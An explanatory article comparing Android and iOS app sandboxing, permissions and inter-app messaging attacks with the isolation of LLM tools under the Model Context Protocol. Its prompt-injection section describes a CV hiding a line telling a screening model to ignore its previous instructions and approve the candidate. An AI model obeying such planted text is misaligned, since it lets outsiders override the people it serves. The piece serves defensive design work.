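# Mobile App Sandboxing as a Precedent for Isolating LLM Tools

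## What do a phone app and an LLM tool have in common?

The phone operating systems Android and iOS use app sandboxing to run software from strangers next to a user's private data. Each app runs inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files, memory, devices and networks the app can reach. To use something outside the sandbox, such as the contact list, an app needs a permission, which is a named right that the system checks before it carries out the operation. Apps can also send one another messages through channels the system controls, which is called inter-process communication (IPC).

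Much as phones run apps from outside developers, products built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now connect a model to outside developers' tools. These tools can search the web, read a mailbox or book a flight. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) compares these products with earlier computing platforms that had not yet properly isolated programs from one another, and draws on phones and browsers for a solution. Phones have a long record of attacks and fixes, but how much of it applies to LLM tools depends on how similar those tools are to apps.

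### Two ways to trust a program

Windows and Linux developed around user accounts. A program runs in the name of the person who installs it and can do whatever that person can do. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues compared this older model with the one that phones and browsers had adopted, in which every app starts with few rights and the system treats it as potentially hostile to other apps.

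User accounts protect people from one another but do little to protect a user from a malicious program. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) uses ransomware as an example. Ransomware encrypts all of a user's files and demands money for the key. This breaks no rule of the desktop model, because the program runs as the user, who has the right to rewrite those files. The same goes for a program that copies saved browser logins or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

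On a phone, each app is a principal, meaning a party that the system identifies and gives rights to. Linux gives each person a user ID and keeps one person's files from another. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android reuses this mechanism, giving each app its own user ID and running it in its own process. The core of the operating system therefore treats two apps as two different users, so one app cannot read the other's data, and it cannot dial the phone without permission. iOS is similar. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app has its own home directory and can reach anything else only through services that the system provides.

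Android had a particular reason to be strict, because it lets users install apps from any source, with no central body to vet them, and encourages apps to offer services to other apps. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who built much of this at Google, write that Android apps are not "fully authorized agents for user actions". An action normally needs the consent of the user, the developer and the platform. When a user shares a photo, for example, the sending app offers it, the user picks a recipient, the receiving app accepts, and the system makes sure that the recipient gets only that photo. Isolating apps also protects careless users, because nobody can trick them into handing over another app's data through an app that can't reach it.

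### How a model calls a tool

An LLM by itself only produces output, so it can write an email but not send it. A tool is a function or service that the model can call through the LLM platform. The platform is the software that keeps track of the conversation, runs the model, offers it tools and carries out its calls. *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

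The worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* is a weather lookup, and it goes like this:

1. The platform places a tool description in the context, which is all the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The description gives a name, get_weather, a sentence on what the tool does, and the one argument it takes, a location.
2. The user's question joins the description in the context: what's the weather in San Francisco?
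3. The model, instead of answering, emits a structured request with the tool's name and the location filled in.
4. The platform reads the request and runs the tool's code, which returns a short text: 15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy.
5. The platform adds this tool result to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole of it. The model now answers, or asks for another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

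During a conversation, the only information a model receives about a tool is the text of its description and results, not its code. That text usually comes from the tool's developer or from a source the tool consulted. Each result also stays in the conversation while the model selects its next calls.

At first every platform had its own way of connecting tools, so developers had to repeat the work for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced these methods with a shared standard. Developers offer tools through an MCP server, which runs either on a remote machine or as a process on the user's computer. The platform connects to the server and, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies, relies mainly on two messages. It sends the first to get a list of the server's tools, with their names, descriptions and expected arguments,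 and the second to call a tool by name. Between the two messages, the model chooses which tool to call, and the specification describes tools as "model-controlled".

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, illustrates the appeal of LLM tools with travel planning. Given a prompt of a few words, an assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary, using a different tool for each step if necessary.

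The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports over 10,000 active servers and 177,000 registered tools by early 2026, with the protocol now under the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. By July, the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tools that can change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% of the total in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to the survey that Acharya and Gupta cite. A mistaken call, which used to produce mostly wrong answers, can now delete a file or send an email.

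The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how the platform and server communicate, but it doesn't confine the server. Its specification recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls and tells platforms to distrust a tool's labels about its own behaviour unless they trust the server, but it leaves enforcement to the platform. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs in a file called a manifest and the system holds the app to them. The paper points out that many MCP servers run as local processes and inherit all the operating-system rights of the agent that started them (an agent is an LLM set to work through a task with tools). Desktop programs traditionally inherit their user's rights in the same way.

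### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Even a well-confined tool returns text that the model reads. Prompt injection happens when text from an untrusted source gets into the context and the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a company that asks an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the system could still control its output by hiding a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

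David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the title of the December 2025 article refers to an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written site runs them. A programmer can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. An LLM has no equivalent separation; it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its instructions or by marking which passages are data. But David C doubts that such measures will ever prevent attacks completely, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

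The phrase adapts a much older idea. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story it describes as nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to another file in SYSX. This required a special right, the "home files license", which let the compiler write to files in its own directory.

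The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote debugging output to the user's chosen file was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. If the compiler had refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it had refused only the billing file, the other sensitive files would have remained exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which it was using for a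 given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that somebody without its authority can get to use that authority for them.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

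Phone apps also became confused deputies when an app with a permission performed a protected action for an app without it. Those apps were ordinary programs, with bugs that someone could find and fix. Hardy's compiler, likewise, wrote its statistics in one place and its debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's tool call has no such separate origin because it comes from the entire context, which can include both the user's request and a stranger's email. A reliable separation therefore has to come from the platform around the model. David C reaches much the same practical conclusion and recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

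### Where the analogy holds

With these pieces in place, the comparison looks like this:

| On a phone | On an LLM platform | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| App | Tool | Third-party code that works close to private data |
| Permission | Tool access | A limit on what that code can do for, or to, the user |
| Message between apps | Tool result | A way for one party's content to influence what happens elsewhere |
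| Operating system | LLM platform | The position between the parties, where checks can go |
| No counterpart | Model | |

A phone app is a close match for an LLM tool. Permissions match less closely, because tools often get broad access all at once. The NSA paper describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that users gave blanket access, which let its tools read private repositories and write to public ones. Android would probably have split that access into separate permissions. Messages match even less closely, because one phone app's message goes to another app, while a tool's result goes to the model and reaches a second tool only if the model includes some of it in a later call.

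A phone has no equivalent of the model itself. A phone app's developer writes the code that decides which messages the app sends and how it handles the ones it receives. Android delivers those messages and checks permissions, but it doesn't interpret their contents to decide what to do next. On an LLM platform, a single model interprets the messages from every tool and chooses all the tool calls, which makes it a shared interpreter. Users also combine tools freely, and a March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project attributes the risk to the session as a whole, since no single server accounts for it.

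The closest counterpart to an LLM on a phone is probably the user. Wu and colleagues note that to email a file from a cloud drive, a user traditionally opens the drive, finds the file and attaches it by hand. An LLM system does these steps itself. People can also be tricked by written instructions, which is why phishing works. But phone designers could treat the user as the person whose consent counted, and a model's consent doesn't count in the same way. The model acts on the user's behalf, and the text it acts on may come from anyone.

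### Three tools and an umbrella

A user's LLM platform might have three tools, each from a different developer. The weather tool has only network access. It sends a place name to a forecasting service and returns the forecast as text. The mail tool can read the user's mailbox and send messages from it. The notes tool stores and retrieves the user's private notes.

The user asks for a summary of today's mail and whether to take an umbrella. Answering requires reading the mailbox and checking a forecast, but not sending mail or using the notes. The people who wrote today's mail are also involved, although they have installed nothing and hold no permissions.

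## How do Android and iOS keep apps apart?

If the weather, mail and notes tools were phone apps, the operating system would stop the weather app from reading the notes, even if its developer had programmed it to try. On both Android and iOS, the kernel, the core of the operating system, does much of this work. It controls memory, files and hardware, and other programs can reach them only through it. But the two systems distinguish between apps in different ways, and Google has added to Android's protections in almost every release.

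### Android's layers

The oldest layer, in use since the first Android phones in 2008, gives each app its own Linux user ID between 10000 and 19999. When several people share a device, Android adds a multiple of 100,000 to the app IDs for each additional person, so the same app has a different ID for each of them. Each app also gets a private directory that belongs to its ID, and the kernel compares IDs whenever a program tries to open a file there. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe this as still the main mechanism separating apps.

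Android's user IDs have a weakness inherited from Linux. A file's owner decides who else can read it, so a developer could open an app's private files to every other app on the phone, on purpose or by mistake. According to Android, malware aimed at email clients and other sensitive apps often targeted files exposed in this way. User IDs also did little to restrict root, the Linux administrator account, whose processes could change the system and read any app's data.

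An app confined to its own directory still needs to request things like the phone's location. On Android, it does so through Binder, the main channel for inter-process communication, which has also been part of Android since 2008. When an app sends a message, the Binder driver in the kernel delivers it and attaches the sender's user ID. Because the driver supplies the ID, an app can't pretend to be another app. The receiving service can then look up what that ID is allowed to do. But the ID identifies only the app that sent the message, not anyone who may have tricked the app into sending it. Android's intents, the messages that ask another component to do something, also travel over Binder.

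SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) took some access decisions away from file owners. It labels every process and file, and a policy shipped with the system lists what processes with each label may do. The kernel refuses everything else, even to root. Android 4.4 (2013) enforced such rules on four powerful system processes, and Android 5.0 (2014) extended them to all programs outside the kernel. But third-party apps still shared one label, so Android relied almost entirely on user IDs to keep them apart. Android 9 (2018) gave each app its own SELinux sandbox, and developers could no longer make private files readable by everyone.

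That last change covered only apps built for Android 9 or later. Google often limits a new restriction to apps that developers have declared as built for a recent version of Android, so that older apps keep working. To get developers to adopt the new restrictions, Google's app store, Google Play, requires new apps and updates to target a recent version.

The kernel can have bugs, and an app that exploits one may escape every other restriction. Apps reach the kernel through system calls, which are requests such as opening a file or starting a process. Android 8.0 (2017) filters every app's system calls with a Linux feature called seccomp, blocking any outside an approved set. The Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Kernel Security Features* requires device makers to include this kind of filter.

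Google had already restricted some of the most dangerous routes from apps to the kernel. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59% of the kernel vulnerabilities apps could reach went through ioctl, a system call that programs use to control hardware devices. Android 6.0 (2015) restricted ioctl and closed off a debugging interface that accounted for another 9%. Android 7.0 (2016) restricted a performance-monitoring call that accounted for 11%.

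An app can also confine a part of itself. By Android 4.3 (2013), developers could run code in an isolated process, which has no Android permissions and can contact only two Binder services. The Chrome browser uses one for its renderer, the code that turns a web page into what appears on the screen. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* explains that Chrome keeps a Binder channel open to control how long the isolated process lives. Chrome's developers isolate the renderer because a hostile page could exploit a bug and take it over, even though they wrote the renderer and have no reason to think it malicious. Android 8.0 also isolated the renderer for web pages that other apps display. In Android 10 (2019), Google moved its own software for decoding audio and video into a tighter sandbox, because it contained about 80% of the most serious vulnerabilities in Android's media components.

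These layers did little to protect files in shared storage, such as photos and downloads. An app with the storage permission could once read nearly all of them. Android 10 introduced scoped storage, which by default limits an app to its own directory and the media files it created. The app needs a permission to read other apps' photos, and it can open a document such as a PDF only after the user picks the file on a system screen. Developers could opt out at first, but Android 11 (2020) removed that option for apps built for the new version.

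Android 11 also limited which other apps an app can detect. Previously, any app could list everything installed on the phone, which might reveal the user's bank, religion or illness. Developers must now declare which apps theirs needs to detect, and Android hides most of the others.

### A refused file and a permitted request

Suppose that the weather app has user ID 10057 and the notes app has 10058. The weather app tries to open a file in the notes app's private directory:

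1. The weather app makes the system call for opening a file. The seccomp filter lets the call through, because every app needs to open files and the filter doesn't check which file it is.
2. The kernel compares user IDs. The directory belongs to 10058 and admits only its owner, so the kernel returns an error.
3. If the notes app's developer had somehow loosened that restriction, the kernel would still apply the SELinux rules. The weather app's process and the notes file have labels belonging to different apps, so the kernel would refuse again.

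The user never sees a prompt, because Android has no permission that lets an ordinary app read another app's private files. A request for the phone's location takes a different route:

1. The weather app's developer has declared the location permission in the app's manifest. The user has granted it, and Android has recorded this in a central list.
2. The app calls Android's location function, which sends a Binder message to the location service. SELinux rules allow ordinary apps to contact that service.
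3. The Binder driver delivers the message with the ID 10057 attached.
4. The location service asks the permission service whether 10057 holds the location permission. If the user has allowed access only while using the app, the app must also be on the screen or showing a permanent notification.
5. The location service sends back the phone's position. Since Android 12 (2021), users have been able to limit an app to an approximate one.

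The kernel alone blocked access to the file. For the location, it only confirmed which app sent the request, and the location service decided whether to allow it. Android handles most permissions this way, although the kernel enforces internet access. Each service must therefore include a check, and the check must be for the right permission.

### Containers and signatures on iOS

iOS can't use user IDs to separate apps, because all third-party apps run as the same user, named "mobile". Instead, each app has a container, a set of directories for its own files, and the kernel enforces a sandbox around the app that keeps it out of other containers. The system picks a random location for the app's home directory during installation. As Apple (2026) explains, since version 13.4 iOS has also kept third-party apps' data in what it calls a Data Vault, which guards the data even against processes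 that have no sandbox.

This arrangement relies on the system correctly identifying which app is running. Apple therefore requires all code that runs on an iPhone to be signed with a certificate it has issued, and it verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. Any change to signed code makes the signature invalid. iOS checks code against its signature as it loads each page of memory, so an app can't alter its own program after Apple has reviewed it. iOS also checks that the code libraries an app loads when it starts come from either the system or the same development team.

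Safari needs an exception because it generates new machine code while running, to execute the JavaScript on web pages quickly. This requires memory that a program can both write to and execute, which the kernel allows only for programs with an entitlement that Apple reserves for itself.

An entitlement is a named right that forms part of an app's signature, so an app can't add to its entitlements after installation. Some entitlements let an app use features such as iCloud, and others let one of Apple's own system programs perform a single privileged operation without running as root. A service can use entitlements to distinguish between two apps that both run as the user "mobile".

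Android requires signatures too, but developers make their own certificates. Android uses these to confirm that an update comes from the same developer as the app it replaces, without establishing who that developer is. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice that fits Android's openness to apps from any source. Apple chose central control, although it must now let users in the European Union install apps from other marketplaces and from some developers' websites.

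iOS apps can offer functions to one another through extensions, such as a photo filter that appears inside another app. An extension comes packaged with an app but runs in its own process and has its own container. It can't read the memory or files of the app that is using it, and the two communicate through a channel that the system controls. If the user has given an app access to the contacts, the extensions packaged with that app get the same access, but an extension doesn't gain the permissions of other apps that use it.

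Developers can also connect their own apps. Apps in the same App Group share a storage area, preferences and stored credentials, and all the apps and extensions in a group must come from one developer account. Two apps from the same company may therefore not be separate in practice.

On iOS, the weather app also fails to open a file in the notes app's container, but here the sandbox blocks it, because the file lies outside the weather app's own container and the two apps share no App Group. File ownership doesn't block the attempt, because the file and the weather app's process both belong to the user "mobile". The signature check doesn't either, because the weather app's valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the app.

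A fitness app reading the user's heart rate from HealthKit, Apple's central store of health data, is an example of a permitted request. The app can't open the database itself and has to go through the HealthKit service. It needs an entitlement to use HealthKit at all, and the user must also have allowed it to read heart rates. Permissions are separate for each type of health data, and for reading and writing. Apps also generally lose access to health data ten minutes after the phone locks.

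HealthKit is unusual in hiding refusals from apps, because an explicit refusal could reveal, for instance, that the user keeps records about a particular condition. If the user hasn't granted read access, the app receives an empty answer, as if there were no data.

### How apps get permissions

Android has five classes of permission, which differ mainly in who can grant them:

| Class | Who grants it | Example |
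|---|---|---|
| Normal | Android, automatically at installation | Using the internet |
| Dangerous | The user, in a prompt while the app is running | Reading the phone's location |
| Special access | The user, by finding the right page in the settings | Reading notifications from other apps |
| Privileged | The device maker, for apps that it pre-installs | Changing carrier billing |
| Signature | Android, for apps signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission | Configuring network interfaces |

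Normal permissions exist mostly so that people can inspect what an app does. Dangerous permissions cover the private data that apps commonly request, and Android groups related ones into a single prompt to avoid prompting users too often. Google deliberately makes special access inconvenient to grant. An app can't display a prompt for it, so the user has to turn it on in the settings.

iOS splits the decision differently. Apple controls entitlements through the app's signature, while the user decides about personal data such as contacts, photos, calendars and the microphone. Some requests need both, as with HealthKit. Users of either system can later withdraw what they have granted.

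Before Android 6.0, the phone listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or go without the app. Mayrhofer and colleagues write that Google abandoned this approach because users weren't equipped to make that decision at installation. Since Android 6.0, an app has had to request permissions that Android classes as "dangerous" while it is running and handle a refusal, though users may not understand these prompts any better.

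Later versions limited when and for how long a permission applies. Android 9 stopped apps from using the camera and microphone in the background. Android 10 let users grant location access only while they were using an app, and Android 11 let them grant some permissions for a single use. Android 11 also began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for several months. Android 13 (2022) made apps ask before sending most notifications.

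Android 16 (2025) began to take the circumstances of a request into account. In Google's example, a navigation app can get the user's location freely during the daily commute, but the phone asks the user to confirm an unexpected request at midnight. An AI model decides when to ask, based on the user's habits, and Google warns that its accuracy may vary. The older permission checks don't have this uncertainty, because they only check whether the user has granted a permission.

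### Where the protection ends

Unless it breaks the operating system's protections, a malicious app can't read another app's private files or memory, and it can't perform a protected operation without the required permission. This holds even if the user willingly installed the app and every reviewer missed the problem.

An app that takes control of the kernel can bypass the checks on user IDs, labels and containers, because the kernel carries them out. On Android, most kernel vulnerabilities have been in hardware drivers from chip makers, which Linux runs inside the kernel, where Android can't sandbox them. Google and Apple therefore keep the most sensitive secrets outside the kernel. Android can keep cryptographic keys in separate secure hardware, so an attacker who controls the kernel can't copy them. The attacker may still be able to use a key through the hardware, so an app can require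 the user to unlock the phone or press a button first. Apple's equivalent, the Secure Enclave, has its own processor and encrypted memory.

Google has also begun to prepare for a compromised operating system. Its 2026 paper devotes six pages to protected virtual machines, small separate systems that remain isolated even if an attacker takes over the rest of Android. Bayton's *What's new in the 2026 Android Security Paper?*, which compares three editions, describes Android's core architecture as largely unchanged since 2023, but these virtual machines as a shift away from the traditional assumption that the operating system can be trusted.

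System services have to be correct too, because a service with a missing check can give protected data to any app that requests it, even if the kernel has no flaws. Information can also leak through interfaces that nobody considered sensitive. For example, some apps without permission to access hardware network addresses read them from files in which the kernel reports its state. Google responded by blocking access to such files by default, with specific exceptions.

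Even if the kernel and every service work perfectly, a phone does little to control what an app does with data it was allowed to access. A weather app needs the user's location, and Android grants internet access automatically, so nothing in the sandbox prevents the app from sending that location to an advertiser. Apple forbids apps to use health data for advertising, but HealthKit can't monitor what an app does with a heart rate after reading it, so Apple has to rely on its rules for developers and on reviewing apps before they reach the App Store.

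Sandboxing is also limited by the user's judgement. Apple says its on-device protections "aren't engineered to protect against choices a user might be tricked into making", and that App Review exists partly to make up for this. Android 16 goes further by blocking some choices. During a call with someone who isn't in the user's contacts, it won't let the user give a newly downloaded app access to the accessibility features, which can let an app control the phone. Scammers often talk their victims through this step.

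What happens to data after an app receives it matters even more for LLM tools, whose results all go to one model. Third-party phone keyboards are one useful precedent. A keyboard receives almost everything the user types, so by default iOS runs it in a stricter sandbox than other extensions, with no network access or other way to send that text out. If the developer requests what Apple calls Open Access and the user agrees, the keyboard moves to the same sandbox as other extensions.

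## How were messages between apps intercepted and forged?

The sandbox keeps the weather app out of the notes app's files, but apps sometimes need to work together. For example, a contacts app can send a map app a request to show an address. Malicious apps on both Android and iOS could exploit such requests without breaking the sandbox.

### How Android picks a recipient

Android apps communicate mainly through messages called intents, which are sent to components, the parts that make up an app. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) describes three kinds of component that receive intents. An activity is a screen the user sees. A service works in the background, for example downloading a file. A broadcast receiver reacts to announcements, such as Android's message that the phone has finished starting up.

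An explicit intent names the component that should receive it. An implicit intent names only an action, and Android looks for a component that can perform it. To make this possible, developers list intent filters in an app's manifest, stating which actions and types of data each component handles. When a contacts app sends an implicit intent to show an address on a map, Android does the following:

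1. It looks through the exported components on the phone, which are the ones that other apps can reach.
2. It compares the intent with each component's filters. A filter matches if it covers the intent's action, data and category, and it may cover much more besides.
3. If one activity matches, Android opens it. If several match, Android asks the user to pick one, unless the user has already set a default.

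When several services matched a message, Android chose one at random. A broadcast normally went to every matching receiver at once. An ordered broadcast went to one receiver at a time, according to priorities set by the receivers' own developers, and any receiver could stop it from going further.

An explicit intent skips the matching. As the Android Developers guide explains, Android delivers it to the named component whatever filters that component has.

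Filters look like access rules, and many developers treated them that way. But "Intent filters are not a security mechanism", as Chin and colleagues put it. A filter is only a developer's description of what a component can do, and Android doesn't check whether it is true. A malicious app can therefore list any action in its filters and become a candidate to receive it. It can also send an intent with almost any action, apart from a few that Android reserves for itself, or bypass another app's filters by naming the component. (LLM tools describe themselves too, which creates a similar problem when a model chooses between them.)

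A developer can protect a component by requiring the sender of an intent to hold a permission. But normal and dangerous permissions are too easy to get, so Chin and colleagues counted a component as protected only if it required a signature permission or one reserved for the phone's own software.

### Stealing an intent

In broadcast theft, a malicious app listens for a message meant for another recipient. Nationwide Bus, an app with arrival times for Korean cities, fetched bus information from a server and then broadcast it so that another part of the app could update the map. Any app on the phone could receive the broadcast and work out where the user was, without the user or the sending app detecting it. If a broadcast is ordered, a malicious receiver can also give itself a high priority, then block the message or change the result passed to later receivers.

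In activity hijacking, a malicious app opens its own screen in place of the intended one. In an example from Chin and colleagues, the user of a donation app taps "Donate Here", and the app sends an implicit intent to open a payment form. A malicious app with a matching filter can open its own copy of the form and collect the card details. Android didn't show which app a screen belonged to, so a good copy was hard to spot.

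The user might still see Android's list of matching apps and pick the right one. An attacker could get around this by giving the malicious component a confusing name, or by building a useful app, such as a web browser, that the user would willingly make the default.

Service hijacking is harder to notice because services have no screen and Android never asked the user to choose between them. Suppose the notes app uses an implicit intent to send each new note to a backup service. If a malicious service also matches the intent, Android may deliver the note to it instead.

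The malicious service can then report that the backup succeeded, even though it saved nothing. Chin and colleagues call this a false response. Hijacked activities can do the same, for example by telling the user that an app has been uninstalled when it hasn't. An app that trusts the reply may act on false information.

Some intents give the recipient rights as well as data. A sender can attach temporary permission to read or write one of its files. An app can also create a pending intent, which another app can send later with the creator's authority. An app that intercepts either kind of intent gains some of the rights of the app that created it.

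### Forging an intent

In intent spoofing, the attacker instead sends an intent to a component whose developer didn't expect messages from unknown apps. One of the apps that Chin and colleagues examined, ICE: In Case of Emergency, showed a user's allergies, medications and emergency contacts on the locked screen for paramedics to read. Some of its receivers listened for messages from Android, such as the one sent after start-up. Registering for these messages also let other apps send intents to the receivers, and the app didn't check that the messages came from Android. A malicious app could therefore remove the medical information from the locked screen by sending its own intents.

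Forged intents can also supply false data. In Nationwide Bus, an attacker could put invented stations and arrival times on the map. In the film app IMDb Mobile, an attacker could trigger an error message that there were no showtimes nearby. A "Settings" button in an attacker's app could also open another app's real settings screen, so that the user changed the other app's settings while thinking they were still in the attacker's app.

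Receivers had trouble defending themselves because they often didn't know who had sent an intent. Binder's sender ID didn't help, because a system service relays intents between apps. *Static Detection and Automatic Exploitation of Intent Message Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* reports that the receiving component got no information about an intent's origin. Developers therefore had to judge an intent by its contents, which the attacker had written.

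### How common the mistakes were

To find out how many apps had these problems, Chin and colleagues built ComDroid, a tool that analyzes an app's compiled code without needing the source. ComDroid follows each intent from creation to sending, recording whether it names a recipient and whether it contains extra data. It warns about implicit intents that an unrelated app could receive. It also checks the manifest and the code for exported components that aren't protected by a strong permission, and warns that an unrelated app could send them forged intents.

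ComDroid can miss vulnerabilities because it follows calls between methods only one level deep and treats an intent as explicit if it is explicit on one path through the code and implicit on another. It also can't determine whether a developer meant to make a component public, so a person has to check the warnings.

ComDroid produced 1,414 warnings for 100 popular apps. The researchers picked 20 of those apps at random and checked all 181 of their warnings by hand, writing attack code where necessary. They found 34 exploitable vulnerabilities in 12 of the 20 apps. Twenty of the vulnerabilities were definite, and 14 depended on tricking the user. Another 16 warnings were bugs that didn't amount to vulnerabilities, and 25 remained unclear. The other 106 were false alarms, although in 100 of them an attack was possible but had only a trivial effect, such as turning on a flashlight.

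The team also reviewed ten popular financial and commercial apps. These were built more carefully, with few exported components, and none put financial data directly at risk, but four had vulnerabilities. One opened a bank's login page with an implicit intent, which a malicious browser could have received. Chin and colleagues took these mistakes by security-conscious developers as evidence that the intent system itself was confusing.

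Later tools covered more apps with fewer false alarms. *Effective Inter-Component Communication Mapping in Android with Epicc*, by Octeau, McDaniel and colleagues, presented one such tool in 2013. Epicc follows intents through a whole program and keeps different paths separate. On 1,186 apps it reported 34,002 potential vulnerabilities, compared with 44,869 from ComDroid. The researchers checked some of ComDroid's extra warnings and found that they were false or less precise than Epicc's. They had not confirmed Epicc's own warnings, so some of the 34,002 may not be exploitable. A firmer result is that only 5% to 6% of exported components required any permission from the sender.

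Another tool, CHEX, looked for paths by which outside data could reach a sensitive operation. It flagged 254 apps, and Gallingani and colleagues report that its developers checked these by hand and found 48 false alarms. A path alone doesn't prove that an attack will work, because the app may check the data on the way, though that check may be too weak. In one of their illustrations, an app accepts a web address only if it contains "example.com", and an attacker can pass this check with "example.com.com".

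Gallingani and colleagues therefore had their tool write the attacks. It turns each path, including any checks along it, into a set of logical conditions, then uses a solver to find an intent that meets them all and still does harm. Of 64 popular apps, the tool flagged 29 and produced working attacks on 26. Most of the apps checked incoming data only well enough to avoid crashing. These figures don't show whether apps had improved since 2011, because the two teams chose different apps and looked for different faults.

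### What Google changed about intents

Chin and colleagues traced most of the vulnerabilities to Android's use of intents for messages both within an app and between apps. Developers often used a made-up action name as a kind of private address for messages inside their app. To receive such a message, a component needed a filter, and adding one exported the component to every app on the phone.

They proposed two changes to Android that would also protect existing apps. Android could offer an implicit intent to the sender's own components first, and it could stop exporting components just because they had an intent filter. In the 20 apps they had checked by hand, these changes would have removed seven of the 34 vulnerabilities. Many of the others involved intents that had to travel between apps, or components that had to receive intents from Android itself.

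Google first removed the random choice between services. Since Android 5.0 (2014), an app that tries to connect to a service with an implicit intent gets an error, so its developer has to name the service. Implicit intents still worked for activities and broadcasts.

The export rule took longer to change. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, notes that a component with a filter was exported by default until Android 12 (2021). Android now refuses to install an app built for that version or later unless its developer has stated whether each such component is exported. This prevents accidental exports by developers who didn't know the rule, but a developer can still export a component unnecessarily or fail to check the messages it receives.

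Android 14 (2023) restricted the use of implicit intents as private messages. In apps built for that version, implicit intents no longer reach components that aren't exported, so a developer who wants to keep a component private has to name it in the intent.

Google couldn't abolish implicit intents, because they let users choose their own map app or browser. When several activities match an intent, Android still relies on the user to recognise the right one.

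### URL schemes on iOS

iOS had no equivalent of intents and their filters. Apps could instead open one another through URL schemes. A scheme is the first part of an address, such as "https" in a web address, and an app can register one of its own. The address yelp://search?terms=Coffee, for example, opens the Yelp app and searches for coffee.

Chin and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a malicious iOS app could register another app's URL scheme, much as an Android app could hijack an activity. They thought iOS avoided the other intent attacks because developers used schemes only for public functions and sent internal messages by other means.

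*Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) found that any app could register almost any URL scheme without a special entitlement. Apple reserved some schemes for its own apps, such as the one for text messages. When two apps registered the same scheme, iOS generally gave it to the one that had registered last, while Android asked the user to choose. An attacker could therefore take over a scheme on iOS even if the victim's app was already on the phone.

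The researchers used this to steal a Facebook access token, a secret that lets an app use someone's account without their password. Pinterest let people log in through the Facebook app, and the attack went like this:

1. The malicious app registers the scheme that Facebook uses to send users back to Pinterest.
2. The user taps "continue with Facebook" in Pinterest. The Facebook app opens and asks for consent.
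3. The user agrees, and the Facebook app opens an address that begins with Pinterest's scheme and contains the token.
4. iOS opens the malicious app and gives it the token.

In another version, the malicious app also took over the scheme that opened the Facebook app. It ran the login itself and then passed the token to Pinterest, so the user was logged in as expected and had no reason to be suspicious.

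The Facebook app couldn't check the recipient in the first attack, because iOS had no function that revealed which app owned a scheme. Pinterest could have detected the second attack by checking which app had opened it, but none of the apps that Xing and colleagues scanned did this. Among 200 popular iOS apps, 138 opened other apps through schemes, and the team's scanner flagged 106 of those as vulnerable. The researchers tried attacks on 20 of the flagged apps, and all 20 worked. Apple's reviewers approved the attack apps for the App Store, and the team then removed them.

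On the Mac, the team found similar faults in other channels. The password manager 1Password received passwords from its browser extension over a local network connection with a fixed port number. A malicious app could receive the passwords instead by claiming the port first. Another attack used the keychain, where Mac apps store passwords. The attacker created an entry with the labels that a victim's app would look for and gave that app access to it. The app then treated the entry as its own and saved a password where the attacker could read it. The keychain attack did not work on iOS because each app could use only its own entries or those of apps from the same developer.

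Xing and colleagues attributed most of these faults to missing authentication. Either the sender had no reliable way to confirm the recipient's identity, or Apple hadn't told developers that they needed to check it.

In 2015, Apple and Google introduced safer links that use ordinary web addresses, which Apple calls universal links and Google calls App Links. A website's owner publishes a file on the site naming the app allowed to open its links, and the phone checks that file. A malicious app can't take over Pinterest's links in this way without also controlling Pinterest's website. Since Android 12, a web link opens in the browser unless an app has been verified for it or the user has approved one in the settings.

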